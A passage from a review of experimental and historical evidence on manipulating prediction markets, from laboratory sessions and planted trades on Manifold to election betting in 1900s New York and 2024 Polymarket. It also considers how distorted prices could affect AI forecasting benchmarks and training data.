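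With nine independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than a third of the time. The finding is more believable because in an earlier experiment by the same pair, with fewer informed traders, the robot raised even the final price when the asset's value was low. Some uninformed traders mistook its purchases for an insider's and drove the price up further.

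The robot also made money, averaging between 1,391 and 1,502 units a round, depending on who knew what, while a trader who did nothing would have averaged 1,367. This suggests that pushing a price need not be expensive, although the market's rules may have helped the robot. Students could not sell shares they didn't own, which limited how far well-informed traders could push an inflated price back down. Even without the robot, an asset worth 125 ended at an average price of 346 when only six traders had partial clues.

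### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) designed the experiment in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each had 300 units and traded a share worth 100 if an event happened and 0 if it did not. Each trader received a clue that was right two times in three, as in Oprea and colleagues' market. Forecasters watched the trading on screen and divided 100 units between the two possibilities, which showed how confident they were.

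In 16 of the 20 rounds of the manipulation session, one manipulator joined the market with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in it. Four experienced traders from earlier sessions took turns as the manipulator. The manipulator knew whether the event would happen, and was paid only according to how much money the forecasters put on the wrong answer. The payment was $6.25 if they put half their money there and $12.50 if they put all of it there. Trading losses cost the manipulator nothing. Everyone knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

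Deck and colleagues compared prices with the probability that a perfect reasoner would have calculated from all eight clues. To check whether extra cash alone would make prices less accurate, they also ran a session without manipulators in which the ordinary traders together had as much money as the whole market had in a manipulated round.

| Correlation with the best estimate from all clues | Ordinary session | Extra cash | With manipulators |
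|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Forecasts by novices | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| Forecasts by experienced forecasters | – | – | −0.03 |
| Forecasts by former traders | – | – | 0.08 |

With manipulators in the market, the price contained almost no information about the clues. Novices' forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the outcomes, which is worse than random guessing. Experienced participants were not systematically misled, but they learned nothing useful.

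The manipulators mostly made the price less informative without making it favour the wrong answer. In the last four rounds, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat. Across all rounds, the average price was about 8 points from the midpoint of 50 when a manipulator was active and about 16 points otherwise. The number of trades per round rose from 16 to 26, which might help an outsider spot manipulation.

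Prices also carried little information for manipulators to destroy. Without manipulators, the average price was 60.5 when the share turned out to be worthless and 70.7 when it paid 100. In one such round, the average price was 56 even though the combined clues implied only a 1.5% chance that the share would pay. An active manipulator cut the price gap between shares that paid and those that didn't from about ten points to four.

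Some information survived in the standing bids and offers, the orders that nobody had yet accepted. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of these orders. The five most successful forecasters in the session followed the balance between bids and offers and ignored prices, while the five least successful followed prices. A developer who downloads only the latest trade price would miss this information.

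Reading the orders takes some skill, though. With a manipulator active, offers to sell outnumbered bids by an average of 4.0 when the share was worthless and 1.9 when it was worth 100. Someone who took any surplus of offers as a sign of low value would have reached the same conclusion in both cases. Deck and colleagues also wonder whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit people's trust in standing orders.

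The manipulators had no reason to care about trading profits, but they made a profit in almost 70% of their rounds, and ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money. Knowing the true value presumably helped the manipulators, so one who knew less would be more likely to lose money.

Deck and colleagues ran only one session per treatment, so that all the forecasters in a treatment would see the same market. A single group of eight ordinary traders therefore produced all 20 rounds in which manipulators were present. If that group happened to trade badly, every round would suffer, and the statistical tests would not detect it because they treat rounds as separate markets. The experiment shows that a determined manipulator can ruin a price, but it is a poor guide to how often that would happen.

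### Budget, motive and direction

Deck and colleagues' manipulators had four times an ordinary trader's money, but that probably doesn't fully explain their success. Half the traders in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulated sessions were manipulators, so they should have had plenty of money between them. But they had little reason to spend it, because they kept their own trading profits and losses and each could leave the manipulation to the other five. Deck and colleagues' manipulators acted alone, didn't bear their trading losses and were paid only if they misled someone.

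The direction of manipulation was also harder to guess in Deck and colleagues' experiment than in the 2006 one. Hanson and Oprea's theory implies that traders can cancel out the part of a manipulator's trading that they expect, and in the 2006 experiment everyone could expect manipulators to push the price up. Deck and colleagues' manipulators wanted a high price when the share was worthless and a low price when it was valuable, so other traders could not correct for the manipulation without already knowing whether the share was valuable.

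A later experiment helps to separate budget from the other two factors. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, gave every trader the same cash and securities. Eight traders bet on which of three possible states was true, with a separate security for each state. In some rounds, two of the eight were manipulators, whose payoffs also depended on which policy four outside "managers" adopted. Manipulators gained 1,000 units if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy and lost 400 if they adopted any other, except for a safe option that paid everyone 100. Each trader's starting cash and securities were worth only 250, so a manipulator had much more at stake outside the market than in it. The other traders didn't know which wrong policy the manipulators favoured.

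Without manipulators, the security for the true state had the highest price in well over 90% of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 68% when the experimenters didn't warn traders about them and 75% when they did, so the warning helped only a little. Manipulators with only a quarter of the market's resources could do serious harm if they had a strong outside motive and other traders couldn't tell which way they were pushing prices.

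Even so, the manipulators were better at hiding the truth than at promoting their chosen falsehood. On average, they could not push the falsehood's price as high as the true answer's. Some managers were still misled, and the manipulators' preferred policy got about twice as many votes as the other wrong one.

No experiment has varied budget, motive and direction one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. Competition between traders seems to matter too. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes an online experiment in which a decision-maker used markets to choose among risky options. The experimenters cancelled bets on rejected options, so a manipulator could distort those prices at no cost. People did so only when they were the sole trader, could move the price far enough, and knew the decision would closely follow the price. Manipulation disappeared when a second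 trader made it risky.

Traders also mislead each other for ordinary profit. *Dynamic Informed Trading* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that more of the informed traders in a simulated market manipulated when the gap between buying and selling prices was narrow. A narrow gap is usually considered a sign of a healthy market, but it also makes it cheaper to buy in order to mislead other traders and then sell again.

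### When people stop trusting a sound price

Choo and colleagues were mainly interested in the managers, who saw all the trade prices and then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 units if the group adopted the right policy and lost 400 if it adopted a wrong one. In half the sessions, the experimenters announced whether manipulators were present. In the rest, managers knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators in each round.

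In rounds without manipulators, managers who knew there were none voted for the policy with the highest-priced security 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for managers who suspected manipulation. Prices pointed to the correct policy just as often for both groups. The suspicious managers would have earned 374 units on average by always following the highest price, but their actual votes were worth only 237. Their increase in votes for the safe option was statistically significant, but their drop in votes for the correct policy narrowly missed the usual threshold.

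Some caution was reasonable, because the managers couldn't be sure which rounds were clean. But always following the highest price in these sessions would have earned a manager an average of 242 across manipulated and clean rounds, against 100 for always playing safe. Managers who knew that manipulators were present did even worse. They voted against the highest-priced security 30% of the time and earned less than the safe option would have paid.

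People may distrust markets for reasons beyond fear of manipulation. Choo and colleagues cite experiments by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu in which some participants had an incentive to manipulate. Markets combined information better than group discussions did, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

### The classic result did not replicate

Most of this research assumes that laboratory markets reliably combine scattered information when nobody interferes. Much of the support for that assumption came from Plott and Sunder's experiment, which had only 11 sessions. Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two versions that had worked, with 144 students, and collected four times as much data.

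In one version, traders could buy a separate security for each possible state, but a winning security paid different amounts to different traders. In the other, a single asset paid everyone the same. Plott and Sunder had reported that prices in both came close to what traders would pay if they pooled their clues. In the new sessions, the theory that traders pool their clues explained prices no better than one in which they use only their own clues and learn nothing from the market. Its predictions were, on average, slightly further from actual prices.

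Corgnet and colleagues also calculated that someone who initially gave the pooling theory a 50% chance of beating its rival should have been 95% confident in it after the 1988 study, but only 0.2% confident after the replication. That drop depends on assuming that any real effect would be as large as the original one, so a weaker tendency to pool information remains possible.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter used the single-asset version, as did Veiga and Vorsatz. Their mostly reassuring results therefore come from a kind of market that does not work reliably even when nobody tries to manipulate it.

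Corgnet and colleagues then tried a third design, with a separate security for each state and the same payoff for everyone. In all eight sessions, prices came closer to the pooling theory's prediction than to either rival theory's. Real prediction markets usually have both features, so the result is encouraging for people who rely on them, but Corgnet and colleagues urge caution until someone else repeats it too. The journal version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), calls the pooling of information in markets "fragile".

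Choo and colleagues' markets also had both features, and their prices were highly accurate without manipulators. Manipulation could therefore destroy a lot of information, which makes their experiment a fairer test than the earlier ones. It also had seven sessions per condition, compared with one in Deck and colleagues' experiment. It is the best laboratory evidence that a motivated minority can damage a market that otherwise works.

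These results may not carry over to real platforms. Rasooly and Rozzi object that laboratory markets differ a good deal from field markets, and that they take so much work to organise that most studies run only a handful. Choo and colleagues' traders had two minutes per round, and nobody from outside could bring in new money or check the news. On a real platform, outsiders can do both before a bet settles.

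## Field experiments with planted trades

Researchers can't tell from trading records alone whether a manipulator has succeeded, because the records don't include where the price would have gone otherwise. If a campaign donor buys heavily and the price rises and then falls back, other traders may have corrected it, or bad news may have arrived. If the price stays up, the donor may have bought just before good news. Researchers can separate these explanations by placing trades themselves and choosing at random which markets to push and in which direction. News then affects the markets in each group alike on average, so a lasting difference between the groups must come from the trades.

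Trades chosen at random also carry no information. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) uses trading records from 6,223 real-money markets to separate the permanent effect of orders on prices from the temporary one. In the median market, a typical surge of orders moved the price by 0.15 percentage points permanently and by another 0.18 points temporarily. The permanent part could reflect something the buyers knew or an error that nobody corrected, but if the trade was chosen at random, it can only be an error.

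### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and then cancelled them, so the experiment cost nothing. He compared each horse with a control horse that started at similar odds. Racetracks pool the bets on a race and divide the money, minus a fee, among those who backed the winner. A horse's odds therefore depend on its share of the pool, and a large bet visibly shortens them. Other bettors may then back the horse because they think the person who placed the bet has inside information, or avoid it because it now pays less.

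Rasooly and Rozzi report that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that their effect on the odds vanished within about 20. Part of this recovery was automatic, because withdrawing a bet removes its direct effect on the odds. The more important question was whether the bets changed what other people did. Camerer found a slight tendency for money to follow the temporary bets, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

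The working paper, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1996), concluded that bettors had not mistaken the planted bets for information. In the published version, Camerer instead suggested that some bettors had and others had not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. This later interpretation is less reassuring for other markets, where traders who mistake planted trades for information might outnumber those who don't.

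Racetrack bettors may also be harder to fool than prediction market traders. A winning bet pays less as more money goes on the same horse, so someone with inside information should wait until the last moment to avoid being copied. A large early bet therefore doesn't look like an insider's. In a prediction market, the buyer locks in a price and has no such reason to wait.

### Fifteen bets on the 2000 election

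The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, offered two kinds of contract on the 2000 presidential election. A winner-take-all contract paid out if its candidate received the most votes nationally, while the payout on a vote-share contract depended on the candidate's share of the vote. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) describe how one of them traded these contracts on 11 dates. On four of those dates the trader bet on both kinds of contract, making 15 bets in all. The trader used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to favour.

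The bets totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the two small markets. But a typical vote-share bet was nearly twice the average daily volume, and a typical winner-take-all bet was 28% of it. Rhode and Strumpf also chose conditions that favoured the manipulator. They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was hard to rule out breaking news, and left further orders standing to support the new price.

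Prices rose by an average of 4% in the first half hour, or two cents on a 50-cent contract. Half of the increase was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. When only one market was attacked, the other barely moved, although both depended on the same vote. Traders who thought the bets reflected political news should have repriced both.

The effect lasted longer when the bets were placed in both markets at once, as a real insider's might be. Prices then stayed about 2% too high for twelve hours and took about a day to recover. The effect of bets in the second half of the campaign also took a day to fade, even though the markets had grown by then. Rhode and Strumpf wonder whether newer, less experienced traders were easier to fool. With only 11 dates to divide into groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

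The small sample also limits the main result. Most of the distortion disappeared quickly, but a leftover error of half a cent would have been indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. And these markets had about a thousand active traders following a single presidential race, far more attention than most questions on a prediction platform get.

### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, where users create the markets and usually decide how they resolve. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first, they bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points; in the second, they bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five; and in the third, they did nothing. They traded once in each market in the first two groups, between December 2023 and April 2024. They then recorded prices every hour for 30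 days and once more at 60 days.

Adjusted for starting prices, the average price right after the trades was ten points higher in the pushed-up group than in the pushed-down group. If other traders had fully corrected the pushes, the gap would have closed.

| Time since the push | Remaining gap | 95% confidence interval | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
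| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

Most of the first month's correction came in the first week. This fits the researchers' model, in which reversion slows as the price nears its old level. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where the price should be near 0% or 100% regardless of earlier trades. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points. The interval is wide because two months of news had moved individual prices far, but it clearly excludes zero.

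The untouched markets allow the effect of each direction to be measured separately. After a week, prices were about 4.4 points higher in the pushed-up group than in the untouched group, and about 3.1 points lower in the pushed-down group. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

A trade in one market might have moved the price of a related one. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided closely related questions from the start. As a further check, they had GPT-4 look for pairs where the answer to one question would reveal a lot about the other, and dropped most of what it flagged. Dropping these reduced the number of pushed markets from 556 to 482 and did not change the result after one week.

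Traders on Manifold could not convert its currency, mana, back into dollars during the experiment, so they may have had little reason to correct a price. But they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, and this mattered to them. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation value of mana to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week. The researchers were still recording prices then, so the rush to donate may have removed some of the mana that traders would otherwise have used to correct prices after the later planted trades, though it can't explain why the effects of the earlier ones lasted.

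### Which markets resisted

Rasooly and Rozzi expected a push to fade faster in markets with more traders, more frequent trading, or an outside forecast that traders could check the price against. They treated a market as having an outside forecast if the same question appeared on Metaculus. All the comparisons went in the expected direction.

| Type of market | Gap after a week | Gap in the other markets | p-value of the difference |
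|---|---|---|---|
| Higher volume in the last 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| More traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| More comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Higher total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

Only recent trading volume is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with five comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The agreement between the rows is some evidence, but weaker than it might seem, because busy markets tend to have more traders, comments and volume at once. The researchers also did not assign these features at random. A question that appears on Metaculus may attract better-informed traders for other reasons, so copying an obscure question there would not necessarily protect its price.

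In the plan for their follow-up experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi mention that only 104 of the markets they had pushed, fewer than one in five, had any trading in the previous 24 hours. The comparison by recent volume is therefore between markets with some trading in that period and markets with none. Much of the persistence probably reflects a lack of attention from traders. Even so, half of the push remained after a week in the markets with recent trading.

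More traders reduced the effect but did not come close to eliminating it in this sample. After a week, the gap was still 6.3 points in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average) and 5.4 points in the quarter with the highest total volume.

### The same test with dollars

In September 2024, Manifold announced a second kind of market that used "Sweepcash", a currency that users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one, minus a 5% withdrawal fee. The interface and pricing formula stayed the same, so Rasooly and Rozzi could test whether real money made prices harder to manipulate. They moved prices in 110 markets up or down by four points, with an average stake of $15.72 and a maximum of $175. They had too few markets to choose from to leave some untouched as a control group. They chose four points instead of five because their first paper was already circulating, and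 identical five-point moves might have revealed what they were doing.

The initial gap of eight points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so traders undid about 42% of the push. That looks faster than in the first experiment, but more of these markets were active. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders undid 43% of the push with Sweepcash and 51% with mana. These results show no sign that dollars protected the price better, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The six-day gap could be from about 1.8 to 7.5 points. Manifold discontinued Sweepcash in February 2025, on the day the researchers had planned to finish collecting data.

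### Why the pushes lasted

The markets in the main experiment were small, with an average of 27 traders and 1,879 mana (about $19) in total trading before the experiment. The registered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2023), required at least ten traders per market, to test markets that somebody might consult. It also excluded any market that would have cost 200 mana (about $2) or more to move by five points, so that the budget would cover more markets. All the planted trades in the final sample together therefore cost at most about $1,100.

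That cap limited the reward for correcting a price as well as the cost of distorting it. Under Manifold's formula for markets opening at 50%, a trader who fully corrects a five-point error in the largest market allowed can expect to make about ten mana, or ten cents payable to charity. In a Sweepcash market of average cost, correcting a four-point error would earn about 60 cents. Few people would research a question for that money, although automated traders, which are common on Manifold, can operate on smaller profits.

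The pushes may also have lasted because they were small enough that the resulting prices still looked plausible. Rasooly and Rozzi expect medium-sized pushes to have the largest lasting effect, since tiny ones have little effect and huge ones aren't credible. Their experiments can't test this because each one used pushes of a single size. If large pushes do fade faster, that could also be because larger errors are more profitable to correct.

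The experiments probably understate the danger in one respect, because the researchers traded only once in each market and never defended the new price. A real manipulator could push the price again after each correction, vary the size of the trades, or post comments that justify the move.

### Small markets as a source of benchmark questions

In quiet markets like most of those in the Manifold sample, a manipulator could distort a benchmark by trading a month before the developer collects the price, because about two-thirds of the trade's effect would remain without further trading. ForecastBench originally took some of its questions from Manifold. AI was the most common topic in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample, with 103 of the 817 markets, and an AI company is most likely to have an interest in those questions.

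How much harm a five-point push can do depends on how the benchmark uses the price. After 30 days, the pushed markets were off by about 3.5 points on average. If a benchmark uses the price only to measure a question's difficulty, as ForecastBench's current formula does, a 3.5-point error in an otherwise accurate price raises everyone's expected score by 0.035², or about 0.0012. Even if someone pushed every question in the set, the gain would be about a fourteenth of the superforecasters' lead over the market. A manipulator who knew the outcome in advance could gain much more. On a question priced at 50%, pushing the price 3.5 points away from the eventual outcome would raise the score by 0.036.

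Manipulation is a bigger worry for a developer who trains on prices, because the model learns to give the price as its answer. Random errors in a training set should partly cancel out, but if someone has pushed up the price on every question about one company's products, the model could learn to be too optimistic about that company. Levy's training run used only Polymarket's busiest questions, but a developer who wants many thousands of questions has to accept quieter markets too.

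None of these experiments shows how a market worth millions would respond. Busier markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample corrected faster, and the Iowa markets, with $167,000 in total trading, recovered within a day. Both findings suggest that large markets should resist manipulation better. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that large markets should be worse at reversing a price change of a given size, because reversing it takes more money and cautious traders may not want to risk that much. They add that a very expensive trade may look more like it came from an informed trader. Testing this would require repeatedly making large bets at random in the few markets that are big enough.

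## Wealthy and partisan traders in real election markets

Trading records seldom show why someone placed a bet. Suppose an unknown buyer spends $1 million on one candidate a week before an election, and the price rises by three points. The exchange's records would be the same whether the buyer was a manipulator who wanted the candidate to look strong, a partisan who overrated the candidate's chances, or someone with better information than the rest of the market.

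The way someone trades can suggest whether they are trying to manipulate the price. People who bet for profit want to pay as little as possible, so they have reason to buy slowly and discreetly. A manipulator may prefer to buy fast, when few others are around to sell. But profit seekers can be impatient too, and Rhode and Strumpf list other reasons for an apparently wasteful trade, such as offsetting a bet on another exchange or testing how much the market can absorb. Even if a trader confessed to manipulation, researchers still wouldn't know how much damage it did, so some place trades themselves to measure the effect.

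### Party money in New York

Before scientific opinion polls, American newspapers printed betting odds as election forecasts, and New York had the largest betting market. Rhode and Strumpf collected odds from 52 elections for president, governor and mayor between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, the busiest year, bettors wagered about $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent.

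Party operatives bet openly in these markets, so the evidence of their motives is unusually good. Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City politics, reputedly kept a special fund for betting. In 1900 its leader, Richard Croker, placed well-publicised bets on the Democratic presidential candidate, William Jennings Bryan, even though he did not favour Bryan.

Rhode and Strumpf found 46 episodes in which a newspaper reported charges of foul play. In 19 of them, someone had allegedly bet real money to move the odds, 11 times for the Democrats and 8 times for the Republicans. The other 27 involved "wash bets", which confederates made with each other for publicity, or bluffs, which were offers that the bettor withdrew when somebody accepted. These had little or no effect on the odds.

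Bets of real money had more effect. In presidential races, when Republicans were accused of manipulating the market, the Democrat's price fell about two points and recovered the next day. When Democrats were accused, it rose about 12 points over two days and then fell sharply. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, the rise after an alleged Democratic attack was smaller but lasted longer, and the price was still above its earlier range when their measurements stopped five days later. They think manipulation had more lasting effects in local races. Half of the alleged attacks came within four days of the election, so the price in a local race could have stayed wrong until people voted.

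Newspaper accusations of manipulation are an imperfect guide to what happened. Reporters were presumably more likely to suspect foul play when the odds had just jumped, and unusually large jumps often partly reverse, whatever their cause. Rhode and Strumpf also can't rule out that real news moved some of these prices. Any manipulation that didn't attract suspicion is missing from the sample.

From 1884 to 1940, the betting favourite won every presidential election except that of 1916, when bettors slightly favoured Charles Evans Hughes over Woodrow Wilson. Democrats complained that money was flowing to Wall Street to worsen Wilson's odds and sway farmers in upstate New York. Other reports accused a financier with no party ties of moving the odds to influence the prices of other assets. The complaints may have been justified, but the election was extremely close, and even an honest market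 will often favour the loser of a close race.

### Berlin in 1999 and TradeSports in 2004

Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, report evidence of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. They also model when manipulation makes such markets a poor substitute for opinion polls. A party has a reason to buy its own shares if the public reads prices as it reads polls. Rasooly and Rozzi accept that studies like this one show that people have tried to manipulate election markets, but doubt that such studies can show how well the attempts worked.

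The fastest attack on record took place on TradeSports, a Dublin-based online exchange whose market on the 2004 US presidential election attracted more than $15 million in trading. On 15 October, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the attack involved only $20,000, but typical trading at the time was about $32 a minute. Within five minutes of the start, the price had recovered enough that the fall was no longer statistically detectable. In an earlier episode on 13 September, the price fell 13 points in 14 minutes, and the effect was detectable for about 45 minutes afterwards.

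TradeSports confirmed that one investor's trades had caused the October crash and complained of "rogue traders" determined to drive down the price of the Bush contract. A commentator accused them of trying to help the Democratic candidate, John Kerry. The trading data contain no names, so the motive remains unproven. But the trades suggest manipulation, because somebody seeking a good price would be unlikely to sell at 10 what others had been buying at 54 a few minutes earlier. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that a trader who bought back straight after the October attack would have lost more than a tenth of the money. The September attack could have made a profit of at most 4%, and probably made none.

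They add that the October attack may have succeeded even though the price recovered. It received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If an AI benchmark had scored forecasts against the market price at its lowest point, a forecast of 54% would have received a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0 just before the attack.

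### Marginal traders and the Romney bets

A market can be accurate even if most of its traders are partisan. Forsythe and colleagues proposed an explanation in 1992, after studying the Iowa market on the 1988 presidential election, where traders were biased towards their own party's candidate. Their "marginal-trader hypothesis" is that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price by betting against everyone else's mistakes.

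The Iowa market was an easy test of this idea. It was open only to members of the University of Iowa, and the Iowa markets limit each trader's investment to $500 (Crane and Strumpf, 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). Under such a limit, no partisan can outspend the marginal traders by much.

In 2012, a trader on Intrade, an online exchange, placed large bets on Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president. Rasooly and Rozzi describe this as an apparent attempt at manipulation. Rothschild and Sethi studied the trading and, according to Crane and Strumpf, found that Intrade's prices leaned towards the views of the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed. If that is right, the marginal traders did not fully correct the price.

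The trader lost the bets when Romney lost the election, but the losses don't show whether the trader was trying to manipulate the market. The same trades would have looked like foresight if Romney had won. A manipulator would have accepted the losses in exchange for a better headline, but a sincere supporter who overrated Romney's chances would have lost the same money.

### The French trader of 2024

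In October 2024, another wealthy trader bet on a Republican, Donald Trump, who this time won. Polymarket's price for Trump rose that month to a peak of nearly 67% and stayed above 55% until election day, according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). The rise coincided with one person's large bets through many accounts. Crane and Strumpf cite a report that put the position at more than $30 million, while Smart and colleagues describe a $45 million bet by a French national. Even if bought entirely at 67 cents a share, a $45 million position held to the end would have made a profit of about $22 million.

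A trader who uses many accounts may be seeking profit or trying to manipulate the market. The extra accounts don't increase the trader's influence over the price, but they hide that one person is doing all the buying. That could help a profit seeker by keeping sellers from raising their prices, or a manipulator by making one person's opinion look like a crowd's.

Sethi, who had studied the 2012 Romney bets, told the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was the likely reason for Polymarket's high Trump price. Crane and Strumpf report that he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Even an expert on the Romney bets could not tell from the trades alone whether this trader was trying to manipulate the price.

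A trader who bets for profit can still push a price too far. The best available comparison is with other exchanges. From 7 October to election day, Trump's chances averaged 59.5% on Polymarket, 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi and one to two points higher than among bookmakers and on Betfair, a British betting exchange. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of this gap the French trader caused.

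The price gap between Kalshi and Polymarket offered an almost riskless profit. At average prices, someone could have bought Trump on Kalshi for 57.1 cents and Harris on Polymarket for about 40.5 cents, spending 97.6 cents to collect a dollar whichever candidate won. The return was about 2.5% before fees, and the money would be locked up until the market settled. Polymarket was also officially closed to American customers, so few people could easily trade on both exchanges. These are probably the reasons the gap lasted even though anyone could see it.

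These figures support two very different readings. The optimistic one is that the market absorbed one of the largest political bets on record, and its price moved by a point or two relative to its rivals. Prediction markets had also rated Trump's chances higher than poll-based models did since mid-August, which suggests that a position built in the autumn was not the main reason for the gap.

The pessimistic reading is that the French trader could have distorted prices on every exchange, because traders on each one watch prices on the others. If he pushed up the price on Polymarket, traders who bought Trump contracts where they were cheaper would have raised the price on Kalshi and Betfair too. The gap between exchanges would then show only the part of the distortion that had not spread. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the markets' agreement does not amount to several independent observations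 and that their data can't identify where the price originated. All the prices could therefore have been several points too high for weeks.

### Why Trump's victory did not settle the matter

Trump won. Crane and Strumpf calculated each forecaster's average Brier score over the last month of the campaign. Every prediction market beat every poll-based model, and Polymarket, where the French trader had bet heavily, had the best score.

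With a single outcome, however, the ranking depends almost entirely on who gave Trump the highest probability. The last column of the table below shows what the same forecasts would have scored if Harris had won.

| Forecaster | Average chance given to Trump | Score after Trump's win | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
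| PredictIt (bets capped at $850) | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | about 51% | 0.241 | 0.26 |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | about 50% | 0.252 | 0.25 |

The order reverses completely. Because Trump won, anyone who pushed his price up improved Polymarket's score, whether or not evidence supported the higher price. If a manipulator had driven the price to 90%, Polymarket would have earned a near-perfect score of 0.01.

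A candidate with a 60% chance is also only slightly more likely to win than one with a 50% chance. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally credible before the election should have considered the 60% forecast only 55% likely to be right after the candidate won. If the true chance were 60% each time, it would take about 150 independent elections, on average, for the results to favour the 60% forecast by 20 to 1.

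Crane and Strumpf's other tests have the same problem. They calculated that a trader who used any of the poll-based models to bet against Kalshi's national prices would have lost at least 92 cents of every dollar, while one who used Polymarket's prices would have gained 73 cents. But the first trader was nearly always betting on Harris and the second on Trump. In each of the seven most contested states, Kalshi also beat both models that published state forecasts. But Trump won all seven, largely on the same national swing, so they are much closer to one test than to seven. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* reports more mixed results for the states, with polls possibly better than Polymarket in Wisconsin and Michigan.

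Longer records are more useful. The favourite in New York's betting odds won 14 of 15 presidential elections, though many of those races weren't close. Crane and Strumpf also cite economist Eric Zitzewitz's study of prediction market returns from 1880 to 2025, which found no sign that markets overpriced candidates of the left or the right. This is good evidence against a steady partisan bias, but it can't rule out distortions that favoured different sides in different years, because these would cancel out in the average.

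### Who the partisans were

During the 2024 campaign, many critics argued that election markets favoured Trump because their traders were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf tested a broader version of this claim with data that Kalshi supplied on individual traders. Of these traders, 86% were male and half were under 30, but Kalshi's trading volume came mostly from Democratic areas. Weighted by money traded, the average Republican vote share in traders' home zip codes was only 28%. If traders had bet on the candidate their neighbours preferred, the market would have favoured Harris.

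Crane and Strumpf then compared traders by how often they traded. The last column of the table shows how many more percentage points of a trader's money went to Republican candidates for every ten points higher the Republican vote was where the trader lived.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money bet on Republicans | Effect of a 10-point more Republican home area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
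| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 28% | 5.1 points |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 53% | 5.6 points |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 54% | 3.0 points |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | 64% | 0.8 points |

Occasional traders tended to bet the way their neighbours voted, but among the most active traders, who supplied nearly all the volume, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Crane and Strumpf call this the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market.

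The estimate for active traders doesn't rule out some partisanship. At the upper end of its confidence interval, a ten-point difference in the local vote would correspond to a 2.4-point difference in bets. These traders' volume came from areas about 23 points less Republican than the country, so the share of their money on Republicans would have been about five points lower. That bias would have lowered Trump's price, so it can't explain why the market favoured him.

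Some frequent traders still bet along partisan lines. About a fifth of the active traders' volume came from people who bet almost entirely on one side. Within this group, the share of money bet on Republicans was 20 percentage points higher among traders in strongly Republican areas than among those in strongly Democratic areas. The other four-fifths came from traders who held substantial positions on both sides and showed no partisan pattern. Such traders can profit from small price differences without having a view on who will win. They will push Kalshi's price back if it moves away from Polymarket's, but may do nothing if both prices are wrong.

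This also limits what the study can show about wealthy manipulators. It tests whether the politics of thousands of traders affected the price. One person with $45 million would hardly change the relationship between zip codes and bets, however far they moved the market. The study's support for the marginal-trader hypothesis is therefore strongest for the bias Forsythe and colleagues had in mind, the ordinary party loyalty of many small bettors.

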